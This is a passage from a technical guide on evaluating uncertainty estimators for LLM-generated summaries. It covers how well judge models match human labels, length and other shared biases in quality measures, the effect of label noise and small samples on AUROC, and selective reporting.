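These results do not show that the measures are generally worse than guessing. In the larger test by Tang and colleagues, the simplest version of SummaC had a balanced accuracy of 58% to 72% on whole summaries, depending on the material. Balanced accuracy averages the share of bad items that a measure flags and the share of good items it passes, so guessing scores 50%. Rare error types could explain part of the difference. The comparison text could explain more of it, since Tang and colleagues compared each summary with its transcript and He and colleagues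 may have used a reference summary. The description of TofuEval mentions no human-written summaries of its topics, so it is hard to tell what ROUGE-L was measuring.

He and colleagues nevertheless conclude that automatic measures can help find the best estimator, because lexical similarity also has the highest mean PRR across the 15 measures. But its lead there is small, at 0.066 compared with 0.037 for the number of semantic sets, and two random rankings of four estimators would have the same winner one time in four. The two rankings here differ only in the order of the last two estimators, but random rankings would agree at least that well one time in six.

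The best estimator also varies with the individual quality measure. Lexical similarity does best on eight measures, the number of semantic sets on six and the sum of Laplacian eigenvalues on one. Of the four consistency measures, which should be closest to labels of factual errors, lexical similarity does best on CTC and the GPT-3.5 grade, and the number of semantic sets does best on SummaC and UniEval. An evaluator who picked one of these four at random would have had an even chance of identifying the estimator that did best against the human annotations.

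### How well judge models match people

Ding and colleagues provide some of the most relevant evidence on newer models, because their benchmark includes summaries by GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B as well as older systems. They excluded sentences that were disputed or had no factual content, then compared each detector's output with the human labels on the rest.

| Detector | Unfaithful sentences found | Flagged sentences that were unfaithful | Balanced accuracy |
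|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71.0% | 69.8% | 82.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 64.7% | 68.1% | 79.3% |
| Qwen3 235B | 39.0% | 80.1% | 68.5% |
| Lynx 70B | 38.7% | 54.2% | 66.1% |
| MiniCheck 7B | 25.7% | 55.4% | 60.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.3% | 90.1% | 60.4% |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 48.0% | 23.8% | 58.9% |

With MiniCheck as the quality measure, about three-quarters of the unfaithful sentences would count as good, and the test would penalize an estimator that correctly gave them high uncertainty. GPT-5 does much better, although its figure may somewhat overstate its accuracy, because it was one of five models whose verdicts Ding and colleagues used to find possible labelling mistakes, which the annotators then reviewed.

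The share of flags that are correct also depends on how common errors are. GPT-5 wrongly flagged about 6% of faithful sentences. If it performed equally well on its own summaries, where only 6% of sentences were clearly unfaithful, about half its flags would be wrong.

In other comparisons, the result varied with the dataset. *Rating Roulette* (2025) tested three judges on a collection of older summary datasets and found Qwen 3 the best overall, but not on every dataset. In *Averaging Bias*, the strongest of five open judges had a correlation of 0.47 with the sentence labels in TofuEval but only 0.28 with those in MSumBench, a 2025 benchmark. Label errors may explain some of the shortfall.

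A judge's accuracy also depends on how the evaluator uses it. GPT-4's balanced accuracy on summaries of the main topics of meetings was 57% when Tang and colleagues asked about the whole summary, and 75% when they asked about each sentence and combined the answers. Newer judges may gain less from sentence-level questions, but this is easy to test. Adding more judges does not always help. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) found that a combination of models did no better than o3-mini-high alone. The paper's judge also tended to pass summaries whose unsupported content annotators had considered benign.

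LLM judges that give numerical grades may use the scale differently from people. According to *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), people gave 89% of the SummEval summaries the top score for consistency, while Gemini-Pro gave it to 18%. Gemini-Flash gave it to 39%, and to 80% when its prompt included four graded examples. PRR depends on the size of the grades as well as their order, so adding a few examples to the judge's prompt could change an estimator's PRR.

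### Validating a measure on a small sample

Evaluators can use published agreement figures to choose which measures to try, but they must test a measure on their own summaries to find out whether it is good enough. The following procedure is a reasonable minimum.

1. Write instructions based on the harm to be avoided, including how to treat outside knowledge and forecasts. Have two people label about 20 summaries, compare their explanations and revise the instructions.
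2. Draw about 300 summaries from the test set, 100 from each third of the uncertainty scores. Hide the scores, the measure's grades and the name of the summarising model from the annotators.
3. Have two people independently label every sentence and explain each error. A third person corrects mistakes and records disputed sentences separately.
4. If the measure has a prompt or cut-off to adjust, do this on a different set of labelled summaries.
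5. Count the bad summaries that the measure passes and the good ones that it flags. Compare these numbers with the disagreements between the two annotators.
6. Repeat the count for each third of the uncertainty scores.

Labelling 300 summaries twice for faithfulness would take about 72 hours at the speed of TofuEval's annotators, and longer documents would take more time. For comparison, *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* used 450 annotated answers.

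If bad summaries are rare, the evaluator can annotate a larger share of the summaries that the measure flags than of the rest, but must then weight the results. Suppose a measure flags 100 of 2,000 summaries, and people check all 100 and a random 200 of the other 1,900. Each bad summary they find among those 200 then counts as 9.5, because 1,900 divided by 200 is 9.5.

The separate set in step 4 guards against a prompt that fits only the examples used to write it. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) adjusted a faithfulness prompt with a DeepSeek model on 540 labelled texts, then tested it on 108 others. DeepSeek's agreement with people, measured by a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses, fell from 0.555 on the first set to 0.350 on the second set. With the same prompt, a Kimi model's agreement barely changed, from 0.712 to 0.711.

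Step 6 can reveal a problem that doesn't show up in overall accuracy. Suppose an estimator is useless, so that people find 20 bad summaries in each third. Measures A and B both miss 15 of the 60 bad summaries and wrongly flag 12 of the 240 good ones.

| Uncertainty | Bad according to people | Flagged by A | Flagged by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest third | 20 | 19 | 10 |
| Middle third | 20 | 19 | 19 |
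| Highest third | 20 | 19 | 28 |

In each third, A misses five bad summaries and wrongly flags four good ones. B misses ten bad summaries in the lowest third and none in the highest, where it wrongly flags eight good ones. If the estimator's score is the third that a summary falls in, its AUROC is 0.50 against both the human labels and A, but 0.63 against B.

The evaluator should therefore also calculate the estimator's AUROC or PRR directly from the human labels. If the result is much lower than the one calculated from the quality measure, as with B, grading thousands more summaries with that measure would reduce the random error in its figure but not correct the overestimate.

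## Ruling out length and other shared biases

Measure B's errors correlated with the uncertainty scores, which made a useless estimator look useful. Estimators and quality measures normally don't use each other's output, so when they agree more than true quality can explain, some other property of the text is probably affecting both. Such a property is called a shared bias, or a mutual bias in some papers. Length is the best-documented example, but wording, copying and a common underlying model can have the same effect.

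### How a shared bias distorts AUROC

Suppose a test set has 50 long and 50 short summaries, and people find 10 bad ones in each group. Length is then unrelated to quality. An automatic measure marks all 20 bad summaries as bad, but also 20 of the 40 good long ones.

| | Bad according to people | Marked bad by the measure | Marked good by the measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| Short | 10 | 10 | 40 |

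Length itself can serve as the uncertainty score, with 1 for a long summary and 0 for a short one. AUROC compares each of the 40 summaries marked bad with each of the 60 marked good, and a tie counts as half. In 1,200 of these 2,400 pairs, the summary marked bad is long and the other is short. Another 1,000 pairs are ties. The AUROC is therefore (1,200 + 500)/2,400, or 0.71. With the human labels, the AUROC is 0.50.

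In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) explain the general mechanism by sorting such pairs by the true quality of their summaries. Let a be the share of summaries marked good that really are good, b the share of summaries marked bad that really are bad, and A the estimator's true AUROC. The measured AUROC is the average success rate over four kinds of pair. A pair is a success if the summary marked bad has the higher uncertainty score.

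| True quality of the pair | Share of pairs | Success rate if labelling errors are independent | Length score in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both labels are right | ab | A | 0.58, on half the pairs |
| Both summaries are good | a(1 − b) | 0.5 | 0.83, on half the pairs |
| Both summaries are bad | (1 − a)b | 0.5 | No such pairs |
| Both labels are wrong | (1 − a)(1 − b) | 1 − A | No such pairs |

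The third column applies if, among summaries of the same true quality, the labelling errors are unrelated to the uncertainty scores. Every estimator's AUROC then moves towards 0.5 by the same factor, so their ranking stays the same on average.

A shared bias changes the success rates. When both summaries in a pair are good, the one wrongly marked bad should have the higher score only half the time. In the example, the wrongly marked summary is always long, so the length score succeeds on 83% of these pairs. Its success rate on correctly labelled pairs also rises, from 50% to 58%, because only 20 of the 60 summaries marked good are long.

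This bias can reverse a ranking. Suppose another estimator, unrelated to length, has a true AUROC of 0.70. Its success rate is 0.70 on half the pairs and 0.50 on the other half, so its measured AUROC is 0.60, which is lower than that of the worthless length score. The bias can also lower a result. A score of 1 for short summaries and 0 for long ones is just as worthless, but its measured AUROC would be 0.29.

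### Evidence from question answering

Santilli and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice. They used four question-answering datasets, four instruction-tuned models of about 7 billion parameters, eight estimators and seven quality measures, some of them with several cut-offs. They also had four people judge each of 450 answers. The table shows how well some of the measures agreed with these annotators, and how strongly those measures' results correlated with answer length.

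| Quality measure | Cut-off | Kappa with each annotator | Correlation with length |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.3 | 0.20–0.21 | −0.6 |
| BERTScore | 0.8 | 0.13–0.16 | −0.7 |
| ROUGE-L recall | 1.0 | 0.71–0.75 | 0.0 |
| AlignScore | 0.5 | 0.82–0.87 | −0.1 |
| Judge model (Qwen2.5 72B) | None | 0.80–0.85 | 0.0 |

The annotators agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.83 to 0.86, so AlignScore and the judge model agreed with people about as well as people agreed among themselves. ROUGE-L with a cut-off of 0.5, which several earlier studies had used, did not agree with the annotators at all. The prompt asked for a complete sentence, while reference answers in such datasets are often only a word or two. "The capital of France is Paris" has a ROUGE-L of 0.29 against the reference "Paris", so it would count as wrong even with a cut-off of 0.3. This would have been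 less of a problem in studies where the models answered in a few words. ROUGE-L recall divides the shared words by the length of the reference alone, so it gives the sentence a score of 1, but it would also give 1 to "Paris, Lyon or Lille".

The estimators depended on length too. Answer length and sequence probability had a correlation of −0.9. As the theory predicts, length used alone as an estimator was competitive with the real estimators when the labels came from ROUGE or an embedding measure, and ranked last when they came from AlignScore or the judge. The ranks of sequence probability and perplexity also changed greatly from one measure to another.

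Length can outperform some other uncertainty measures even when a language model judges the answers. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), another study of question answering, used GPT-4o mini to label answers as right or wrong. For Mistral 7B with worked examples in the prompt, the AUROC was 0.713 for the average length of ten sampled answers, 0.635 for perplexity and 0.732 for semantic entropy. Wrong answers tended to be longer. Refusals may account for part of this, because the study counted them as wrong and a refusal is usually longer than a short answer.

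The same study shows that the direction of a length bias can be hard to predict. Perplexity correlated with answer length at 0.84 for Llama 3.1 8B and −0.42 for Mistral. In another experiment, the researchers repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers, which added no information. After four repetitions, an AUROC based on ROUGE labels rose from 0.852 to 0.964.

### Length and quality in summaries

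Neither study tested summaries, but the same arithmetic applies to a summary graded by word overlap. If a summary repeats the 16-word ferry reference exactly, its ROUGE-L is 1. Adding "The ferry entered service in 1987 and has a green funnel" lowers the score to 0.74, although the notice supports every word.

Other measures favour longer summaries. *Play the Shannon Game With Language Models* (2021) proposes two measures of how much a summary helps a language model predict the source document. On 1,700 summaries from SummEval, these measures had correlations of 0.54 and 0.43 with summary length, while expert ratings had correlations of −0.01 to 0.21. *LLMs as Narcissistic Evaluators* (2023) reports that most versions of BARTScore also graded longer summaries higher when used without a reference. Versions trained on XSum's one-sentence summaries were an exception.

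In *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) had two base models summarise 2,000 XSum articles and fitted straight lines to show how AlignScore and the uncertainty scores changed with summary length. With both axes rescaled, AlignScore had a slope of 0.062 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.126 for Gemma 2 9B, so longer summaries scored slightly higher. Sequence probability gave longer summaries higher uncertainty. Perplexity and mean token entropy gave them lower uncertainty, although averaging over tokens is meant to remove the effect of length.

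Their correction uses a training set to predict uncertainty and quality from length alone:

Predicted uncertainty = α × length + β

Predicted quality = γ + δ × length

Corrected score = uncertainty − predicted uncertainty − predicted quality

Subtracting the uncertainty predicted from a summary's length leaves the part that length does not explain. Suppose the average uncertainty is 0.30 for 20-word summaries and 0.50 for 40-word ones. A 20-word summary with a score of 0.40 is 0.10 above average for its length, and a 40-word summary with a score of 0.45 is 0.05 below. The shorter summary is therefore more uncertain for its length, even though its raw score is lower.

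Subtracting the predicted quality restores any real relation between length and quality. If average quality falls from 0.80 at 20 words to 0.60 at 40 words, the corrected scores are 0.10 − 0.80 = −0.70 and −0.05 − 0.60 = −0.65, so the longer summary is again the more doubtful one. This step requires uncertainty and quality to be on comparable scales. The researchers left it out for machine translation, where quality hardly depended on length.

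The table shows the results on XSum, with AlignScore as the quality measure.

| Estimator | Slope with length, Llama | PRR before and after, Llama | Slope with length, Gemma | PRR before and after, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.142 | 0.33, 0.36 | 0.054 | 0.35, 0.38 |
| Perplexity | −0.261 | 0.37, 0.37 | −0.295 | 0.35, 0.37 |
| Mean token entropy | −0.283 | 0.36, 0.35 | −0.320 | 0.33, 0.36 |
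| Lexical similarity | 0.029 | 0.09, 0.10 | 0.019 | 0.04, 0.09 |

The gains are small for summarization, whereas in translation the correction raised the PRR of Llama's mean token entropy from 0.44 to 0.58 on one language pair. The largest gain in the table is for lexical similarity with Gemma. That estimator barely depended on length before the correction, so most of its gain must come from the added quality trend.

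This is a problem because both the trend and the final grades came from AlignScore. AlignScore tests whether one text supports another, so covering more of an article should not by itself raise the grade. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* nevertheless suggests that longer summaries score better because they may capture more of the essential content. Longer summaries may instead contain more copied sentences, or AlignScore may favour longer texts. Ramprasad and Wallace found that AlignScore gives higher grades to summaries padded with empty phrases.

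If the trend comes from an error in the measure, the correction copies that error into the uncertainty score. In the example with 100 summaries, the biased measure makes long summaries look worse. An estimator that gave every summary the same score would have an AUROC of 0.50 before the correction. Afterwards it would rank summaries by length and reach 0.71 against the measure, but its true AUROC would still be 0.50. Anyone who uses this correction should therefore fit the quality trend to human labels.

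### When longer summaries really are worse

Removing the effect of length can also discard useful information, because each extra statement in a summary may be false. If people confirm that long summaries are more often bad, an estimator that responds to length is detecting a real difference in quality.

Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, found a strong link between length and unsupported content in RAGTruth, a collection of model outputs in which people had marked every unsupported passage. For Llama 2 13B, 27% of the shortest fifth of outputs contained an unsupported passage, compared with 85% of the longest fifth. The number of tokens had an AUROC of 0.75, better than any of the 46 estimators in the study. Within each fifth, length had an average AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.57.

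RAGTruth combines summaries with answers to questions and texts written from structured data, so part of the trend may reflect differences between these tasks. Still, people assigned the labels, so bias in an automatic measure can't explain the trend. On XSum, AlignScore results suggested the opposite trend, so an evaluator can't assume that longer summaries are worse on every dataset.

Even if the length effect is real, an organisation still needs to know whether the estimator adds anything to a word count, which is trivial to compute. In the experiments by Agnimo and colleagues, the answer depended on the model. For Mistral 7B, sequence probability and claim-conditioned probability kept AUROCs between 0.64 and 0.75 within every length quintile. For both Llama 2 models, the same estimators were near or below chance.

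If every claim is equally likely to be false, reading the longest summaries first helps the clinic find more errors per summary opened, but not per minute of reading. Suppose each claim has a 5% chance of being false, independently of the others. A summary with 4 claims then has a 19% chance of containing an error, and one with 12 claims has a 46% chance, so length predicts which summaries contain errors. But a reviewer who checks the longer summary reads three times as many claims and finds three times as many false ones on average, so the number of errors found per claim is the same.

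A length effect can also disappear after the test. If the clinic later limits every summary to 100 words, an estimator that worked mainly by detecting long summaries will lose most of its value.

### Other causes that estimators and measures share

An estimator and a quality measure may compare texts in the same way. Lexical similarity and ROUGE-L, for example, both rely on word overlap, so unusual wording can give a faithful summary both a high uncertainty score and a low grade. The same concern applies to the CoCoA results discussed earlier, where both the estimator and the quality measure used AlignScore.

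Shared biases can be less obvious than length bias. Santilli and colleagues suggest that rare words could bias both token probabilities and word overlap, since an unusual word tends to have a low probability and is less likely to appear in the reference.

Estimators trained on graded examples can also learn the biases of the grading measure. Santilli and colleagues trained two probes, small classifiers that predict correctness from a model's hidden states, one on ROUGE-L labels and the other on a judge model's labels.

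| Correlation of the probe's confidence with | Probe trained on ROUGE-L | Probe trained on the judge |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L labels (cut-off 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Judge labels | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Length | −0.7 | 0.0 |

Each probe does well against the kind of label it was trained on. A probe trained and tested with ROUGE-L would therefore look like a good estimator, even though it had mostly learned to recognise short answers.

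Using one model as both estimator and judge is risky for a similar reason. Suppose a model writes 100 summaries, 20 of which are bad, and fails to detect the errors in 10 of the bad ones. As estimator, it assigns high uncertainty to the 10 bad summaries it detects and low uncertainty to the other 90. As judge, it marks only those same 10 as bad, so the AUROC is 1.00, although it would be 0.75 against the true labels. Santilli and colleagues warn of this problem but did not test it. They expect accurate judges to reduce it, because a judge that makes few errors can share only a few with the estimator.

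Some measures also favour particular models. *SMART* (2022) reports that measures built on a pretrained model rank summarisers built on the same model too high. This bias matters when a test pools summaries from several models, because an estimator can then do well just by giving lower uncertainty to the favoured model's summaries. If one model wrote all the summaries, raising every score equally would not change their order.

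Copying is another shared cause, because it can raise both token probabilities and grades. In the *SMART* study, all the automatic measures ranked extractive systems higher than people did. As with length, some of the advantage is deserved. *Play the Shannon Game With Language Models* found that experts' consistency ratings favoured copying even more than its own two measures did, and suggested that paraphrased summaries contain more invented facts. But an estimator that only detects copying can't distinguish an accurate paraphrase from a false one.

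### Checks for shared bias

The easiest check is to use each summary's word count as an uncertainty score and calculate its AUROC, once against the automatic measure and once against the human labels from the validation sample. An AUROC well below 0.5 matters as much as one well above it, because it means shorter summaries tend to be rated worse.

| Length against the automatic measure | Length against human labels | Likely explanation |
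|---|---|---|
| Far from 0.5 | Near 0.5 | The measure is biased by length |
| Far from 0.5 | Similarly far, in the same direction | Length is related to real quality |
| Near 0.5 | Far from 0.5 | The measure misses a real length effect |
| Near 0.5 | Near 0.5 | No steady trend with length |

With 60 bad summaries among 300, chance alone can move the human-label AUROC between about 0.42 and 0.58, so only large differences are informative. ROUGE-L may also give low grades to summaries much shorter or much longer than the reference, and AUROC can miss this bias because the two effects can cancel out. A plot of the average grade against length would reveal it. The same check works for copying if the evaluator replaces the word count with the share of the summary's four-word sequences that occur in the source.

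Next, the evaluator can sort the summaries into length bands, calculate each estimator's AUROC within every band and average the results. In the example with 100 summaries, the length score is constant within each half, so its AUROC falls from 0.71 to 0.50. Wide bands leave some of the effect of length. *UMAS* (2026), a study of systems of several language models, divided outputs into four bands, and the average AUROC of length fell from 0.663 to 0.560. *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* (2026) matched good and bad answers within the same length bands, which lowered the AUROC of length to between 0.50 and 0.53. Matching discards answers that have no partner, so it requires a larger test set.

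Controlling for length can change which estimator is worth the computation. *U-Space* (2026) compared estimators on exam questions, maths problems and trivia. With length controlled, P(True) and two other estimators fell below the simpler predictive entropy in eight of nine comparisons. Semantic entropy, which requires extra samples, beat predictive entropy by an average of only 0.1 percentage points.

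However, grouping summaries into length bands does not correct wrong labels. In the example, 20 of the 30 long summaries marked bad are actually good. The estimator with a true AUROC of 0.70 would score 0.57 in that band and 0.70 among the short summaries. A large difference between bands is a reason to check the labels.

To measure how much information an uncertainty estimator adds beyond length, an evaluator can fit a logistic regression that predicts quality from length alone, then add the uncertainty score and see how much the AUROC rises. In the *UMAS* study, the proposed estimator raised the AUROC by an average of 5.6 percentage points, and the gain was statistically significant in 14 of 20 settings. The result can still mislead if the quality labels have other biases, because an estimator that shares those biases will also appear to add information.

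The evaluator should therefore repeat the test with a quality measure that works differently from the estimator.

| Estimator | Measure that may share its errors | More independent check |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | ROUGE-L | Sentence-level grades by a judge model that compares the summary with the source |
| Lexical similarity | ROUGE-L or BLEU | The same |
| Semantic entropy | SummaC with the same inference model | A judge model or another inference model |
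| CoCoA with AlignScore | AlignScore | A judge model |
| P(True) or stated confidence | A judge based on the same model | A judge from another company, or people |

Even an independent judge may have a length bias. In *Penalizing Length*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested automatic measures of translation quality on professional translations that they treated as error-free. They started with one segment of a document and added the segments that followed, up to a total of five. The longer text scored lower on all six measures, including four judge models, with average drops of 1.5 to 13.5 points out of 100 depending on the measure and language.

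Zhang and colleagues then tested the judges on 1,759 pairs of translations that had the same meaning but different lengths, and that two professional annotators had rated as equally good. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B had almost no preference, but Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the longer version about 59% of the time. A judge may therefore penalise extra content and still favour wordier phrasing.

An evaluator can run both experiments on 50 summaries that people have found faithful. In the first, the evaluator adds a supported sentence to each summary and grades them again for faithfulness. In the second, the evaluator rewords the originals at greater length without changing their content, has someone confirm that they are still faithful, and grades those too. If the average grade changes in either experiment, the faithfulness measure is responding to length, and any estimator that also depends on length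 needs a separate test against human labels.

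## Allowing for label noise, small samples and selective reporting

A quality measure with no length bias or other shared bias can still mislabel some summaries at random. On average, these errors favour no estimator, but they make good estimators look weaker and hide real differences between them. Small test sets add noise, and a researcher who tries several measures or settings can then report a chance result as a discovery.

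### What random label errors do to AUROC

Suppose that half the summaries in a test are bad, and that the quality measure gives each summary the wrong label with probability p, whatever its uncertainty score. AUROC compares a summary marked bad with one marked good. If A is the true AUROC, the summary marked bad has the higher score

- with probability A if both labels are right, which happens in (1 − p)² of pairs
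- with probability 0.5 if one label is wrong (2p(1 − p) of pairs)
- with probability 1 − A if both labels are wrong (p² of pairs).

Adding up the three cases gives

Measured AUROC = A(1 − 2p) + p.

With 10% of labels wrong, a true AUROC of 0.80 is measured as 0.74, and a perfect 1.00 as 0.90. Ielanskyi and colleagues give the formula behind these figures, and Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) derive an equivalent one in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*.

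The formula requires equal numbers of good and bad outputs, a condition that Ielanskyi and colleagues state only in their appendix. When bad summaries are rare, the same error rate does far more damage. Take 1,000 summaries, 100 of them bad, and reverse 10% of the labels in each group:

| | Marked bad | Marked good |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 90 | 10 |
| Good | 90 | 810 |

Only half of the 180 summaries marked bad really are bad. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, prove a formula that covers this case. If a and b are again the shares of "good" and "bad" labels that are correct,

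Measured AUROC = 0.5 + (a + b − 1) × (A − 0.5).

Here a is 0.988 and b is 0.5, so the AUROC's distance from 0.5 shrinks by slightly more than half. The true AUROC of 0.80 is measured as 0.65, not 0.74, and even a perfect estimator would score 0.74. The running-total PRR shrinks by the same factor, from 0.60 to 0.29.

Equal numbers of correct and wrong answers are uncommon, even in question answering. In the experiments by Ielanskyi and colleagues, the judges accepted 92% to 96% of the instruction-tuned models' answers on SQuAD. If 6% of answers are wrong and 10% of labels are reversed at random, an AUROC of 0.80 falls to 0.61.

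False alarms cause nearly all of this loss. The table again assumes 100 bad summaries among 1,000 and a true AUROC of 0.80.

| Errors of the quality measure | Measured AUROC |
|---|---|
| Misses 10% of bad summaries, flags no good ones | 0.80 |
| Misses no bad summaries, flags 10% of good ones | 0.66 |
| Both | 0.65 |

For such a test, an evaluator should therefore usually prefer the judge model with fewer false alarms, even if it misses more bad summaries. The missed summaries still matter if they are all of one kind, because the test would then contain few examples of it.

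*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* proves that the expected ranking of estimators is preserved only if a + b is greater than 1. Even then, the differences between estimators shrink along with their scores. Two estimators with true AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.75 would be only 0.024 apart in the example, and sampling error can easily hide a gap of that size.

An evaluator who has estimated a and b from human labels can also use the formula in reverse, dividing the measured AUROC's distance from 0.5 by a + b − 1 to recover the true AUROC's distance from 0.5. Errors in those estimates carry over to the result. If people have checked 50 of the flagged summaries and found 25 bad, a 95% confidence interval for b runs from about 0.36 to 0.64, and the corrected AUROC could be anywhere from 0.73 to 0.92, before allowing for any other source of error. The correction also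 fails if the label errors are related to the uncertainty scores.

In any single test, random labeling errors can affect some estimators more than others. If a test has 10 bad and 90 good summaries, an AUROC of 0.70 means that the bad summary has the higher uncertainty score in 630 of the 900 pairs. If the summary with the lowest score is good but the measure marks it as bad, the AUROC drops to 620/979, or 0.63. An estimator that gave the same summary a high score would gain from the mistake. Judge models make such errors likely, because the same judge can give a different label when run again. Ielanskyi and colleagues point out that most earlier work ignores this.

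### How precise an AUROC is

Even with perfect labels, a different sample of summaries would give a different AUROC. Hanley and McNeil, in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, introduced the usual approximation for the size of this variation. For n₁ bad and n₀ good summaries,

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₀),

where SE is the standard error, Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). Q₁ estimates the chance that two random bad summaries both have higher scores than one good summary, and Q₂ the chance that one bad summary has a higher score than two good ones.

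For an AUROC of 0.70 with 10 bad summaries among 100, Q₁ is 0.538 and Q₂ is 0.576. The numerator is 0.21 + 0.44 + 7.70 = 8.34, and dividing by 900 gives 0.0093. The standard error is the square root of this, 0.096.

| Bad summaries | Good summaries | Standard error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 0.096 | 0.51 to 0.89 |
| 10 | 990 | 0.093 | 0.52 to 0.88 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.052 | 0.60 to 0.80 |
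| 100 | 100 | 0.037 | 0.63 to 0.77 |
| 100 | 900 | 0.030 | 0.64 to 0.76 |

Adding 900 good summaries to the first test barely improves the precision of its AUROC. A paper that reports an AUROC on "1,000 summaries" without the number of bad ones omits the number that most affects that precision.

Evaluators can do this calculation before labelling anything. The medical study *The utility of angiopoietin-2 and blood cell-derived biomarker indices* used the formula to check whether 193 patients would be enough. With an expected AUROC of 0.75 and 41 patients in the smaller group, the interval was 0.66 to 0.84, which the researchers judged precise enough. For summaries, a pilot of about 100 can give a rough estimate of how many are bad.

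The formula itself is less reliable when there are few bad summaries. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1* compared it with a method that uses the individual scores, on forty datasets. The two agreed closely, but the largest disagreements were on the datasets with only 8 and 16 positive cases.

The remedy for this problem is to label more bad summaries. The bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the test set, does not solve it. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) simulated tests of 30 to 100 items, with 10% in the class of interest, and found that the ordinary bootstrap's 95% intervals rarely contained the true value even 90% of the time. The simulations used F1, which combines precision and recall, so the shortfall may differ for AUROC. *Performance uncertainty in medical image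 analysis* (2026) attributes nearly all such failures in classification to class imbalance and warns that no choice of interval method can fix them.

### Comparing two estimators on the same summaries

Two estimators can have wide, overlapping confidence intervals and still differ reliably. If they score the same summaries, a sample with unusually subtle errors lowers both AUROCs, and this shared variation cancels out of the difference. *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests* gives the variance of the difference:

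Var(A₁ − A₂) = Var(A₁) + Var(A₂) − 2 Cov(A₁, A₂)

Hanley and McNeil's follow-up, *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983), gives a table for estimating the correlation between the two areas. If both AUROCs have a standard error of 0.096 and their correlation is 0.8, the difference has a standard error of 0.061. Treating the results as independent would give 0.136. The smallest difference that a 95% interval could separate from zero is therefore about 0.12 if the correlation is included and 0.27 if it is ignored. With the same correlation, a test with 100 bad and 900 good summaries would lower this smallest difference to 0.04.

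A paired bootstrap does the same job without a formula for the correlation, and it works for PRR as well:

1. Draw as many summaries as the test set contains, at random and with replacement. Some will appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Keep each summary's quality grade and both uncertainty scores together.
3. Calculate the result for each estimator on this sample and record the difference.
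4. Repeat 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences is the confidence interval.

Drawing separate samples for the two estimators would lose the advantage of pairing. If the test set has several summaries of each document, the evaluator should draw whole documents, because a confusing document may make all its summaries worse. With only ten bad summaries, this interval is likely to be too narrow, for the same reason as the others.

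Researchers often use benchmarks to test more broadly whether one estimator tends to outperform others across many models and datasets. Amit and colleagues compared confidence scores with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the paired differences by size and checks whether the positive or negative ones dominate. Each comparison had over 500 pairs of results, but these came from about 50 models on the same six tasks. Related models tend to make related errors, so the pairs provide less information than 500 independent experiments would. A low p-value from such a test also doesn't show that the winning estimator will be better on a particular organisation's documents.

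### Choosing the measure after seeing the results

Ielanskyi and colleagues tested how much a researcher could improve a method's ranking just by choosing the quality measure. They evaluated 14 scores on question answering, including simple ones such as answer length. For the reference ranking, they averaged the results from many judge set-ups. They then searched for the measure and settings that put each score among the top three most often.

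| Score | Share of cases in the top three, average over judges | Share with the most favourable measure |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the least likely token | 0.125 | 0.500 |
| Answer length | 0.312 | 0.562 |
| Negative log-probability of the greedy answer | 0.375 | 0.688 |
| Predictive entropy | 0.000 | 0.188 |
| Semantic entropy, adjusted for length | 0.562 | 0.667 |
| Token probabilities weighted by relevance | 0.062 | 0.062 |

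If the rankings were random, each score would reach the top three 21% of the time. The least-likely-token score goes from well below that rate to more than twice that rate, although the estimator doesn't change. Answer length, which uses no information about the model's confidence, is in the top three in most cases.

The exact increases in the table are less certain than they look. The reference values are all multiples of 1/16, so they probably come from 16 combinations of model and dataset, and the value for the least likely token would have risen from two combinations to eight. Some of the favourable values, including those for perplexity and semantic entropy, are multiples of 1/9. The most favourable measure for these scores may have covered fewer combinations, so part of their increase could come from leaving out difficult cases.

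The experiment did not include summaries, where the wide disagreement among quality measures probably leaves even more room for manipulation.

Selective reporting can also make a useless estimator look good. If a researcher tests ten unrelated and useless estimators on 100 summaries, 10 of them bad, the best will have an AUROC of about 0.65 on average. The effect would be smaller with ten versions of one estimator because their scores are related. This can happen without any intent to mislead, such as when a researcher tries a few temperatures and similarity functions and reports only the best one.

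### Averaging over judges and prompts

Ielanskyi and colleagues propose several remedies. For tasks without exact answers, they use several judge models, with different prompts, to label every output, then calculate the AUROC separately for each judge and average the results. With a single judge, the standard deviation of an estimator's AUROC was as high as 0.04, as large as many differences between methods. Using four judges halved this deviation, and using more than about ten reduced it little further.

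However, the halving follows from arithmetic. The researchers drew judges at random, with replacement, from a fixed pool, and the average of four independent draws always has half the standard deviation of one. This would be true even if every judge in the pool were badly wrong, because the standard deviation measures how far the judges' results vary around their own average, which may be far from the truth.

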